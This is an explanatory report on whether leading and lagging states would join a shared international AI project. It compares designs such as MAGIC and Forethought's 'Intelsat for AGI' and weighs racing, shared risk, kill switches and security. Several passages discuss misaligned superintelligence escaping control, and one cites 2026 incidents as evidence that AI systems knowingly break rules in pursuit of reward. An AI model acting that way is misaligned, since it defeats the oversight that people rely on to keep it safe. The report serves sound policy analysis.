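# Why leading and lagging states would or would not join a shared international AI project

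## What a shared AI project is and when a state would join

A shared AI project is an organisation in which several governments jointly fund, oversee and carry out the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2023, researchers have drafted several designs for one, often under the name "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that its member states fund and govern together. A government invited to join can accept, stay out and rely on its own or another country's companies, or build something else with partners it prefers.

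According to a University of Oxford account of a proposal to which Ben Harack contributed, a mid-sized economy acting alone has two options. It can depend on one of the two leading states for frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and lose some of its sovereignty, or it can go without and accept a weaker economy and military than its peers have. The proposal is for such countries to build frontier AI together instead. A country whose own companies already make the best systems has neither problem, so a shared project offers it much less.

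Several of the designs are meant to eventually produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work. Definitions vary. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses an unusually demanding definition, under which the system must also do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Some researchers expect superintelligence, which is AI well beyond human ability, to follow soon after AGI.

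The first state to build superintelligence might gain a lasting advantage over the others. It might also lose control of what it had built, because an AI system can pursue aims that its developers did not intend, a failure known as misalignment. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a racing country risks losing control of its AI, losing the race, and setting off a war.

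### Who leads and who lags

In late 2026 the leading state, meaning the one whose developers have the most capable systems, is the United States, with China close behind. President Donald Trump said in September that the country was "leading China, and all others" and would continue to do so. Every other state is a lagging state, a term that covers both China, a close rival with frontier companies of its own, and countries with no such companies. Middle powers such as France, Canada and Japan, which some authors call bridge powers, have money, talent or an important place in the chip supply chain, but no lead in frontier AI. The capability gap is the distance between the leader and a given follower, which analysts usually measure in months or in computing power.

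Whether the two front-runners are racing is disputed. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, at least in public, and they note that much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry. Whether an American official expects a Chinese sprint will affect how they judge the alternatives to a shared project, but it is not obvious in which direction, because a sprint would make going it alone more dangerous while also giving the United States more to lose by slowing down for partners.

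### What joining has to be worth

A state's outside option is what it expects to get if it does not join. Its participation constraint is the condition that membership be worth at least that much to it. Both terms come from economics.

Ana owns a car that costs her €200 a month. Ben has no car and spends €150 a month on taxis and buses. They could share a new car for €300 a month. Suppose it would serve each of them exactly as well as what they have now. Ana would then pay up to €200 and Ben up to €150. The zone of agreement is the range of splits that leave neither of them worse off, in which Ana pays between €150 and €200 and Ben pays the rest.

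Now suppose that Ana dislikes having to ask before she drives, and would pay €60 a month to avoid it. The most she will contribute drops to €140, and the two of them can raise only €290. The zone is now empty, because no split of the bill is acceptable to both. Haggling over the bill won't change that, but a rule that gives Ana first call on the car might, provided Ben doesn't mind it too much.

Governments would likewise bargain over both control and money, and control may well matter more to the leader. The leader's alternative to joining is another way of developing AGI. Forethought compares an international project with three alternatives: a project run by the US government alone, private companies under regulation, and a global project led by the United Nations. The US could choose either of the first two without anyone's permission, and both would keep control in American hands. A US-only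 project would leave other countries comparatively shut out and, at worst, facing "total disempowerment".

### The main designs

The oldest and most demanding design considered here comes from *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposed a single institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Cloud-computing providers, which already track the size of the jobs they run, would have to refuse jobs above that limit, and the signatories would check each other's compliance. To make the ban last, members would also monitor the supply of advanced chips and withhold them, along with the blueprints and machinery for making them, from states that stayed out or broke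 the rules. The limit would fall over time because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

Work inside the facility would go slowly. Researchers would start from the largest models of 2023 and look for designs that people can understand and keep within bounds. They would move on to stronger systems only after proving the existing ones safe, and would stop and wait if they could not. Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. Machines would be cut off from the internet, and scientists would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring" and could face prison for disclosing secrets. These measures are meant to prevent technology leakage, the passing of know-how, designs or model weights to members' own programmes or to outsiders. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

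Hausenloy and colleagues would let every state join. They want broad participation in the ban but would limit participation in the laboratory, so most members would see little of the research. All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results like those from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Later, if the systems proved controllable, the benefits would include gains from automating a large part of ordinary work.

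That is a decent offer for a country with no AI companies, but the leader has less obvious reasons to join. The paper's case for joining focuses on states that a technology race would otherwise sideline and on developing countries that cannot control foreign corporations by themselves. The United States would have to shut down its companies' independent frontier work. In return, it would get a lower risk of catastrophe and an equitable share of something it now has largely to itself. Its decision would then depend almost entirely on how large its leaders believe that risk to be. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside and give no voting rule or budget. They do sketch a route in which the United States and a few other countries first pass national moratoriums, which then lead to a treaty.

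Miotti, one of the three, has since called on governments to ban superintelligence now, which would not require anyone to share a laboratory (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). The 2023 paper had given its aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship".

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) starts from terms that Washington might accept. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Other countries would get meaningful influence over a small number of decisions, and the United States would make the rest. The founders would be the United States and eight allies that either already share intelligence with it or supply the chip industry. Taiwan is an obvious candidate because of its chip industry, but Forethought leaves it out so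 that China could still join later.

The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Its monopoly is less strict than MAGIC's. In outline, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty lets a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations if the project approves and can verify that the model will not meaningfully automate AI research. Forethought describes the series as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications, and has no current plans to take it further.

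*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an institution that would strengthen Europe's economy and security from the first day and could later advance the frontier of AI itself. It would use weighted voting, in which some members' votes count for more than others', partly based on how much each has invested. Major decisions would need more than a simple majority, so a large enough group of members, called a blocking minority, could stop them.

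The three designs differ on nearly every term that a finance or defence ministry would check.

| | MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | European "CERN for AI" (Petropoulos and colleagues) | "Intelsat for AGI" (Forethought) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Develop advanced AI as safely as possible | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, and a stronger Europe | Safe AGI, then superintelligence, with no single country in control |
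| Members | Open to all states | EU and European Economic Area states, the UK, Switzerland and Canada at first | The US and eight allies as founders; others may buy in |
| Monopoly | Worldwide, above a compute threshold | None; works with private companies and licenses models to them | Members stop frontier training elsewhere, with supervised exceptions |
| Control | Member states; voting rule left open | Board of member governments; votes partly follow investment | Votes follow investment; US majority, with wider consent for major decisions |
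| Funding | Member states; no figure | €30–35 billion over three years from the EU, governments and companies | Members and companies buy equity and share the profits |

MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would also change what a state gets by refusing. Under MAGIC, a state that stays out loses access to advanced chips. Under Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, non-members that refrain from unapproved frontier training and from attacking members receive cheap access to some models, a share of the equity and promises to respect their sovereignty, while other non-members lose all AI-related trade with the project's members. A project can therefore meet a state's participation constraint by making membership better or by making the alternative worse. The choice affects how members behave after joining, since a state that joined to escape a chip embargo has a strong reason to look for another supplier. The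 more a compliant non-member receives, the less it gains by paying to join, although Forethought cares more that such countries stop racing than that they sign.

States must also expect the deal to hold after they sign it. Forethought fears that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI exists, so it proposes giving the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them could later gain by breaking it.

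A fourth design takes high-containment laboratories as its precedent. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, weighs a joint laboratory against an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme by one country. For the joint laboratory's operating protocols and decision-making, the paper draws on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens under the strictest containment. It also covers how the joint laboratory would protect sensitive research, prevent leaks, and identify and respond to global security threats from advanced AI.

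The biological comparison suits a government that already thinks the material is dangerous and would rather handle it with others watching. It fits less well commercially. Countries run their own Level 4 laboratories, and nobody expects a virus sample to earn much money, but an AI model that is too dangerous to release may also be its developer's most valuable asset.

### Three things called a "CERN for AI"

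"CERN for AI" is the most popular analogy in this field and among the least precise. People use it for at least three different organisations, and the leading state would have to give up something different to join each.

One form is a safety research centre. Elliot Jones, in a 2024 essay for Chatham House, the London policy institute, considers a body that would study the safety of advanced models and produce public goods such as benchmarks and auditing tools. It would be unlikely to control the most capable systems, so it would depend on the companies that do. The leading state's companies could keep building, but they would have to open their models, training data and design details to an international staff. Some tests might even require the ability to copy a model outright, which would create risks for trade secrets and security. If the centre also adopted CERN's rule of one council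 vote per member state, the United States would have no more say over that access than the smallest member. Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research might succeed even where more ambitious schemes fail, and there is good reason to agree, because the leading state would give up relatively little. This is partly because the centre could not stop a company from doing anything, and without legal duties to share information it would see only what the companies chose to show.

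The European institution proposed by Petropoulos and colleagues has the same name but does not require the United States to join. The relevant participation constraints are therefore those of Germany, France, Britain and the other prospective members. The United States would make no concessions, but it might lose some researchers and customers to a new competitor, and some influence over allies that now depend on its companies.

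The name also covers a merger of the world's leading AI efforts. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, describes a civilian project that pools the resources of many countries and companies and over time becomes the leading developer. A complete merger would leave only one developer in the world, as in MAGIC. The leading state would have to give up its separate lead, a much larger sacrifice than opening a few models to inspection. Brundage's plan makes this easier to accept by proceeding in stages. A small but growing coalition would first work together on secure chips and data centres, then on safety research and a plan for scaling up, and only after that on capabilities. A leading state could join the early stages without giving up its lead, and could judge its partners before combining capabilities work with them.

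Brundage himself has doubts about the name, since it leaves open who belongs, what would induce them to join, and whether the project replaces private development or operates alongside it. When a student in the lecture asked why the idea was controversial, he answered that it could go against some parties' interests. He later decided this was wrong and that the main obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan, above all one that fits the incentives of companies and countries. The two answers are closer than he suggests, because whether any plan can fit those incentives depends on the parties' interests. A better plan can reveal terms that all of them would accept but nobody had noticed, as the rule about first call on the car might do for Ana and Ben. But if the leader values sole control more than anything the others can offer, no such terms exist, and his first answer was right.

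## The case for the leader to pool its AI development

A leading state might accept a smaller share of control if it thought a race could end with nobody in control. A misaligned superintelligence that escaped from a data centre in Texas or Shenzhen would threaten Americans and Chinese alike. The United States and its rivals therefore have a stake in each other's caution, which racing tends to reduce.

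Suppose that sole control of superintelligence is worth 100 to the United States, and its share of a joint project is worth 60. Racing alone carries a 20% chance of losing control of the AI, and the joint project carries a 5% chance. If losing control simply meant gaining nothing, racing would have the higher expected value, 80 compared with 57. The joint project is better only if losing control is a loss of more than about 153 on the same scale. Anyone who equates losing control with human extinction will easily accept that it is that bad, but an official who pictures an expensive failure will not.

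### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two premises of people who want the United States to race, without defending them. The premises are that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over all others, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman then ask what would happen to a state that raced.

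If the United States pursued superintelligence alone, it would risk war before the project was finished. Superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage only if the technology could defeat rivals' nuclear deterrents and arrived suddenly, since rivals could match gradual gains. China and Russia would have grounds to see a project with that potential as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres and chip plants while they still could, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

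Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. It might hide the project, but the buildings, power use and staff would be very hard to conceal. Or China might choose not to attack because it expected to win, or at least to keep up by stealing American research. In that case the United States would not have the comfortable lead that was supposed to give it time for safety.

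A racing state that avoided war would still have to control the system it had built. The paper argues that this danger is greater if the racers are right that such a system could overwhelm every army, though it gives no probability of failure. No system would be worse to lose control of. It would also have to pull far ahead of every other military and AI system, which probably means that its abilities would increase very quickly. Engineers would then have little time to find new methods of control when the old ones stopped working.

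If the United States wins the race and its AI follows instructions, the few people directing the AI, in a company or a government office, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over the rest of the world. That would make a coup far easier, so a race meant to protect liberal democracy from China could end it in the United States.

Some supporters of racing accept much of this but reply that a race is unavoidable, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument as a prisoner's dilemma, with the scores in the middle column below, but rejects it. The right-hand column changes one of those scores to show Katzke and Futerman's view.

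| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). Katzke and Futerman think that the risks of war, lost control and domestic tyranny make racing worse than mutual restraint, even if the rival holds back. In this situation, which they call a trust dilemma, a state does best to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to race only if it expects its rival to race.

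The worse a mutual race would be, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. With the scores in the right-hand column, it should hold back if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will. If a mutual race is worth 1 instead of 2, about 67% is enough. Katzke and Futerman make the same point in general terms and conclude that an agreement could survive even if inspectors missed some cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution against reading much into such scores beyond their order, so the percentages only illustrate how the required confidence changes.

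The paper also gives an example in which racing remains rational. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead because the risk is lower. On these figures, an agreement would change the decision only if it brought the total risk from holding back below 10%.

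Katzke and Futerman propose a verified agreement not to build superintelligence, rather than a laboratory to build it jointly, so their argument fits awkwardly with Forethought's proposal for a project founded by the United States and eight friendly countries. China would have as much to fear from that coalition's superintelligence as from an American one, and by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning it might attack either. The argument about war therefore supports a shared project only if China is a member or trusts its terms.

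### What the leader would have to believe

Shared risk would justify a joint project to American leaders only if they believed that the risk is high, that pooling would reduce it, and that rivals would otherwise keep racing. If China were going slowly anyway, the United States could slow down too without sharing anything.

Researchers' estimates of the risk vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Some people who have worked at the leading companies give higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several of their estimates of the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put it above 10% within a decade.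 Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Only Williams's estimate includes a condition that an agreement between states could change.

People who publicly announce a number are hardly a random sample. In the survey described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts for their top three concerns up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by just 26.8%, and concentrated power came second. These results are compatible with the 5% median, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5%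 and still worry more about a more likely harm. The probability of extinction matters more to a government deciding whether to give up a lead than where experts rank it among their concerns.

National security officials are closer to that decision. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and technical experts. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe had already reached the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain American leadership. The sample is small, and the work was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

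The survey closed before several cybersecurity incidents in 2026 in which developers lost control of frontier models, and Tkeshelashvili is sure these would have influenced the answers. Rendall and colleagues cite one of them, a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Such cases make it easier for officials to imagine a loss of control, but they are far less serious than the threat to national survival on which *The Manhattan Trap* depends.

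In November 2026 an official warning about AI came from China, the lagging side, when the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. The essay warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China scholar Matt Sheehan knows of no stronger language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It is consistent with a report in The Straits Times (2026), *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which describes Chinese policymakers as already preparing for some of these risks.

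Four days after the essay appeared, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of their meeting adds little detail. The month before, Rendall and colleagues found that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. So the evidence that influential people in China take the risk seriously is stronger than the evidence that the American leadership does, and the American leadership would have to give up a lead.

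Even a leader that fears losing control of AI might race. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival. The United States makes this choice in the example with the 10% and 20% risks.

Whether pooling would lower the risk is harder to test, because no state has tried it. The main argument for pooling is that it could give developers more time. Forethought argues that a project with a monopoly could pause for a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion, and that these pauses could be hugely valuable. By then the project could also use AI systems for safety research, so each month would produce more of it than a month does now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the objection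 that slowing all AI development today would also slow alignment research if researchers need powerful models to learn how to align them. A late pause partly meets this objection because the powerful models would already exist.

On the other hand, the larger training runs that Forethought wants would bring AGI sooner, a trade-off it says it would gladly accept for more control over the later stages. It also worries that a bureaucratic project might handle a dangerous system incompetently, and that more participants would make secrets harder to keep. *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the same proposal, says in a footnote that its author has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he or she now gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If they do, the leader has much less to gain by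 trading control for safety.

The evidence on whether rivals are racing is also mixed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", but jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI more than in superintelligence. These companies' ambitions don't show that China has a national crash programme. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Washington would be unlikely to loosen them if it were set on winning a race.

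The argument from shared risk is strongest if China would race by default but would stop on terms the United States could accept. If China is not racing, the United States has little need to offer concessions in return for its restraint. If China is certain to race whatever happens, even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted. They consider such certainty implausible, partly because a state's own behaviour affects whether its rival races.

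### Free riders and weapon locks

A leader who believed all of this might still hope that another country would slow down instead. Reducing the risk of lost control benefits every country, including those that did nothing to reduce it. If the United States gave up part of its lead to make development safer, China would also be safer and would have more time to catch up. Chinese leaders could say the same of any sacrifice they made. Roussel and colleagues' game-theoretic model includes such a case, which they call Subversion, in which the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard races to overtake it.

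Katzke and Futerman would argue that the laggard gains nothing by sprinting for superintelligence, because it would risk losing control of its own AI. That argument would persuade only a government that shares their view of the danger. It also doesn't cover a milder kind of free riding, in which the laggard closes the gap at its usual pace while caution slows the leader. Forethought's plan to reward outsiders who stop frontier training, and to cut off AI trade with those who don't, would at least penalize free riding.

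A leading state can share some safety measures without losing much of its advantage. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. The United States had reason to want them on Soviet weapons too, because a launch by a rogue Soviet officer could have destroyed American cities. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Other accounts date the offer to 1971 and add that the Soviets developed a similar system.

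But when China asked for information about the locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that sharing it would reveal too much about American weapon design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws on a study of such cases by Ding, who found that complex safety technology is harder to share than simple technology because the two sides have to work together closely and each risks exposing secrets. Alignment methods may well be complex in this way. An engineer can explain the idea of a coded lock without describing the bomb, but a method for aligning a model may make little sense without details of how its developers trained it.

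During the Cold War, the United States responded to a shared danger by giving the Soviet Union the idea of a lock on nuclear weapons, but it kept the rest of its weapons programme to itself. A leading AI state could likewise share its alignment research, and would get some of the safety benefits of pooling without giving other states a vote on its AI development. It would prefer a joint project only if it thought that sharing research was not enough, most likely because rivals in a hurry would not take the time to use it.

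### What partners could offer

Besides the fear of misalignment, Forethought cites several benefits that the United States could get from partners, beginning with money. It expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight allied founders would together hold 15% of the equity and invest in proportion, so they might put about $150 billion towards a run of that size. That money would be much more useful to an American government that planned to pay for AGI itself than to one that left the bill to private investors.

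Forethought thinks sharing costs would matter more to American leaders who saw AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. Leaders who expected an intelligence explosion would be willing to pay far more and would take foreign threats more seriously. Forethought considers a joint project more likely under this second group, but thinks leaders with the first view, or one close to it, are more likely to be in office.

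An international project might also make it easier to recruit talent, though this benefit is more speculative. Foreign researchers might grow uneasy about helping to build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant, and some of the best American researchers might refuse to work for a purely national project or accept its security rules. Forethought suggests that an international project would especially help recruitment if the president were unpopular with AI researchers. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how people would behave in conditions they have never faced, and high salaries might overcome many objections.

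A secure supply of chips is probably the best thing partners can offer, because the United States cannot secure one by decree. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Members could give the project priority, help these firms expand, and perhaps reserve the most advanced chips for it. The offer is incomplete, however, because Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group. The government with the most influence over TSMC would have to join later or cooperate from outside.

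The last inducement is a check on power at home, which addresses Katzke and Futerman's worry about a coup. If foreign governments had votes and kill switches, an American faction would find it harder to seize the AI. Congress, the courts and the public might value that a good deal. A president would have to accept limits on the presidency, and might do so mainly out of fear of what a successor could do.

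### What partners and rivals could threaten

Forethought also lists threats that other countries could make if the United States went ahead alone, though it considers many of them "far outside the current realm of likelihood". It expects them to become more likely if governments come to believe that AGI is close and that whoever lacks it risks total disempowerment. It also argues that weak threats might be enough because its plan asks so little of Washington, and says that they were enough when governments founded Intelsat.

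Withholding chips or lithography machines would do the most damage, and allies could do it without using force. But it would block new data centres without shutting down existing ones, so the threat weakens as the leader installs more chips. Allies would also be antagonising the country that protects many of them. A threat to supply China instead would be even less credible from a government that fears Chinese AI more than American AI.

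Closing markets to American AI is easier to imagine, since governments often restrict foreign products. American companies would lose sales, but the threatening country would lose access to the best systems, and that loss would hurt more as the systems improved. A ban on working for American AI projects would have a similar weakness, because researchers could emigrate. Forethought's other suggestion, a rival programme among democracies modelled on Airbus, is a credible threat only if AGI is far enough away for them to build one.

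Finally, a country could threaten sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making this the basis of deterrence, with each great power prepared to disable a rival's project if that rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. Such a threat would make developing AI alone less attractive to the leader. Unlike Canada or Japan, China could plausibly make this threat against the United States, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would work well. Cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and a strike on American data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that still looked harmless.

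They make an exception for a rival whose AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A state might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Katzke and Futerman point to a war game in which the runners-up in an AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This gives the fear some support, although players in a game do not face the consequences of a real war. The threat of sabotage would be most believable when there was least time to negotiate a shared project, so it can help bring one about only if the leader takes it seriously years earlier.

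## The case for the leader to keep its lead

Official American policy puts the benefits of being first ahead of the dangers of racing. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) presents AI as a race that the United States has to win. In the White House announcement of the plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable". According to the plan's introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits".

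Under the plan, allies would mainly be customers. The United States would sell them its chips, models, software and standards as a package, and they would adopt its export controls. If they sold China goods that American firms were barred from selling, Washington could respond with secondary tariffs, or with a rule that extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. The plan's international chapter gives allies no vote on how American companies develop AI.

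If export deals and tariffs already secure chips and open markets for Washington, partners have less left to offer in exchange for votes in a shared project, which makes it harder to persuade Washington to join.

Policy since then has kept the same aim. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The following month, he again named global AI dominance as the goal in an order against state AI laws. But Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, found that a comprehensive strategy was getting little attention even after the plan.

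The plan leaves development to private companies. Others who want America to stay ahead would have the government lead a national AGI project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued at greater length for a government project that June in *Situational Awareness*. He still expected close allies to contribute under American leadership, as Britain did to the atomic bomb. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal prefers to keep the lead through close ties between officials and private laboratories, and warns that government overreach would slow innovation.

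### What the prize is worth

The military argument for staying ahead is that a short lead in superintelligence could be worth decades of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner compares such a lead to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with much newer technology defeated Iraq's large army in about a hundred hours of ground fighting. A government that expects such a large advantage has little reason to share it. A milder economic argument is that the leader's firms would collect the profits and its engineers would write the standards that everyone else has to follow.

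Both arguments assume that the lead will last. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay reposted by Kritik Bakis (2026), notes that some analysts expect rivals to copy each breakthrough quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. If copying is easy, sole control is worth less, but other countries will also offer less to join a shared project because they can wait a few months and copy the leader's advances.

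RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* questions whether the frontier is the right place to lead. RAND is an American research organisation that does much of its work for the government. The paper compares the AI competition to a marathon, in which countries gain by spreading AI through their economies, rather than a sprint to AGI. On this view, the leader would lose less by sharing frontier development but would also have less reason to do so, because its main task would be getting hospitals and factories to use existing models.

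If the sprinters are right that the prize is decisive, China has all the more reason to stop the United States from winning it, which was Katzke and Futerman's point about war. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise conclude that mutual restraint at the frontier is the rational choice for each state. That conclusion depends on the payoffs, so officials who value being first highly enough will not share it. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report some evidence of this from RAND exercises on an imagined AGI crisis. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, an effect the belief can have even if it is false.

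### Whether a lead buys safety

One argument for keeping the lead starts from the premise that superintelligence is dangerous. Suppose American developers are twelve months ahead of China when they find that they cannot reliably control their newest system, and that fixing this will take six months. They can stop, fix it and still be six months ahead. With a two-month lead, they would have to choose between going ahead with a dangerous system and falling behind China. For this reason, Aschenbrenner favors a lead of a year or two over one of a month or two. Anyone who accepts this argument will see a joint laboratory with China as giving up the safety margin.

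*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* supports the argument under some conditions. It compares cooperative development, a bid for strategic advantage and a global moratorium under different assumptions. Cooperation does best if there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. Seeking an advantage becomes more attractive if time is short or alignment is moderately hard, particularly when cooperation looks unlikely. The result for moderate difficulty makes sense, because the extra six months would be unnecessary if alignment were easy and too short if it were extremely hard.

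However, a lead makes AI safer only if the companies that hold it use it to slow down, and a company that slows down alone may lose its own position. If OpenAI pauses for six months while an American competitor is one month behind, the United States stays ahead of China but OpenAI falls behind its competitor. The government would have to make all the companies pause together or merge their work. This is perhaps the best reason to prefer a national project to a private race, and it counts against the Action Plan's reliance on private innovation and light regulation. Companies might slow down voluntarily, but they can drop a commitment more easily than they can ignore a law. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026)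 assesses.

The safety argument also conflicts with the primacy argument, because each month of delay for safety shortens the lead by a month. A government that refused to join a shared project because it valued its lead might be the least willing to use that lead for a pause.

The size of the lead also depends on how the leader behaves. A visible national project could lead China to spend more, steal more or attack. The RAND commentary *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to base stability on threats of sabotage, but it also warns that fear of a rival's superintelligence could start a preventive war. It recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. These steps might make a solo project safer, though a country openly trying to dominate will find it hard to reassure others.

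In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues propose a way to get the extra time without a lead. In their scenario, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. They had earlier predicted that the present race would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Their plan needs an agreement that holds for many years, whereas a lead, in principle, needs nobody else's consent. An American official who agrees with them about the danger but doubts that China would keep such an agreement will still prefer the lead.

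### Slow decisions and more spies

An intelligence explosion could require a year's worth of decisions in a week. Forethought concedes that bureaucracy could make a joint project fall behind its competitors. Its proposal would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions by simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, including decisions about what values and aims to train into the models, whether to release their weights, and when to deploy them.

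That answers the complaint about routine delay, but a president who wanted to use a new system in a military crisis would still need foreign consent to deploy it. Extra members would make shutdowns faster, though, because every founding country would have a kill switch, and the project could probably stop more quickly than it could start. Whether this is a defect depends on whether wrongly holding a system back seems worse than wrongly using it.

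More members would also give foreign intelligence services more people to recruit. The physicist Klaus Fuchs joined the Manhattan Project as part of the British team and gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Excluding the British would have kept him out, but not Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, Americans who also passed secrets to the Soviets from Los Alamos. The security of a shared AI project should be compared with that of today's private laboratories, and Forethought thinks greater government involvement might improve on theirs.

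### Rivals who join to learn

A member can also learn openly. Chinese engineers could spend two years in a joint project, take part in its best work and go home with knowledge of its training methods that no treaty could take away. This objection follows naturally from the Action Plan's stated aim of preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment."

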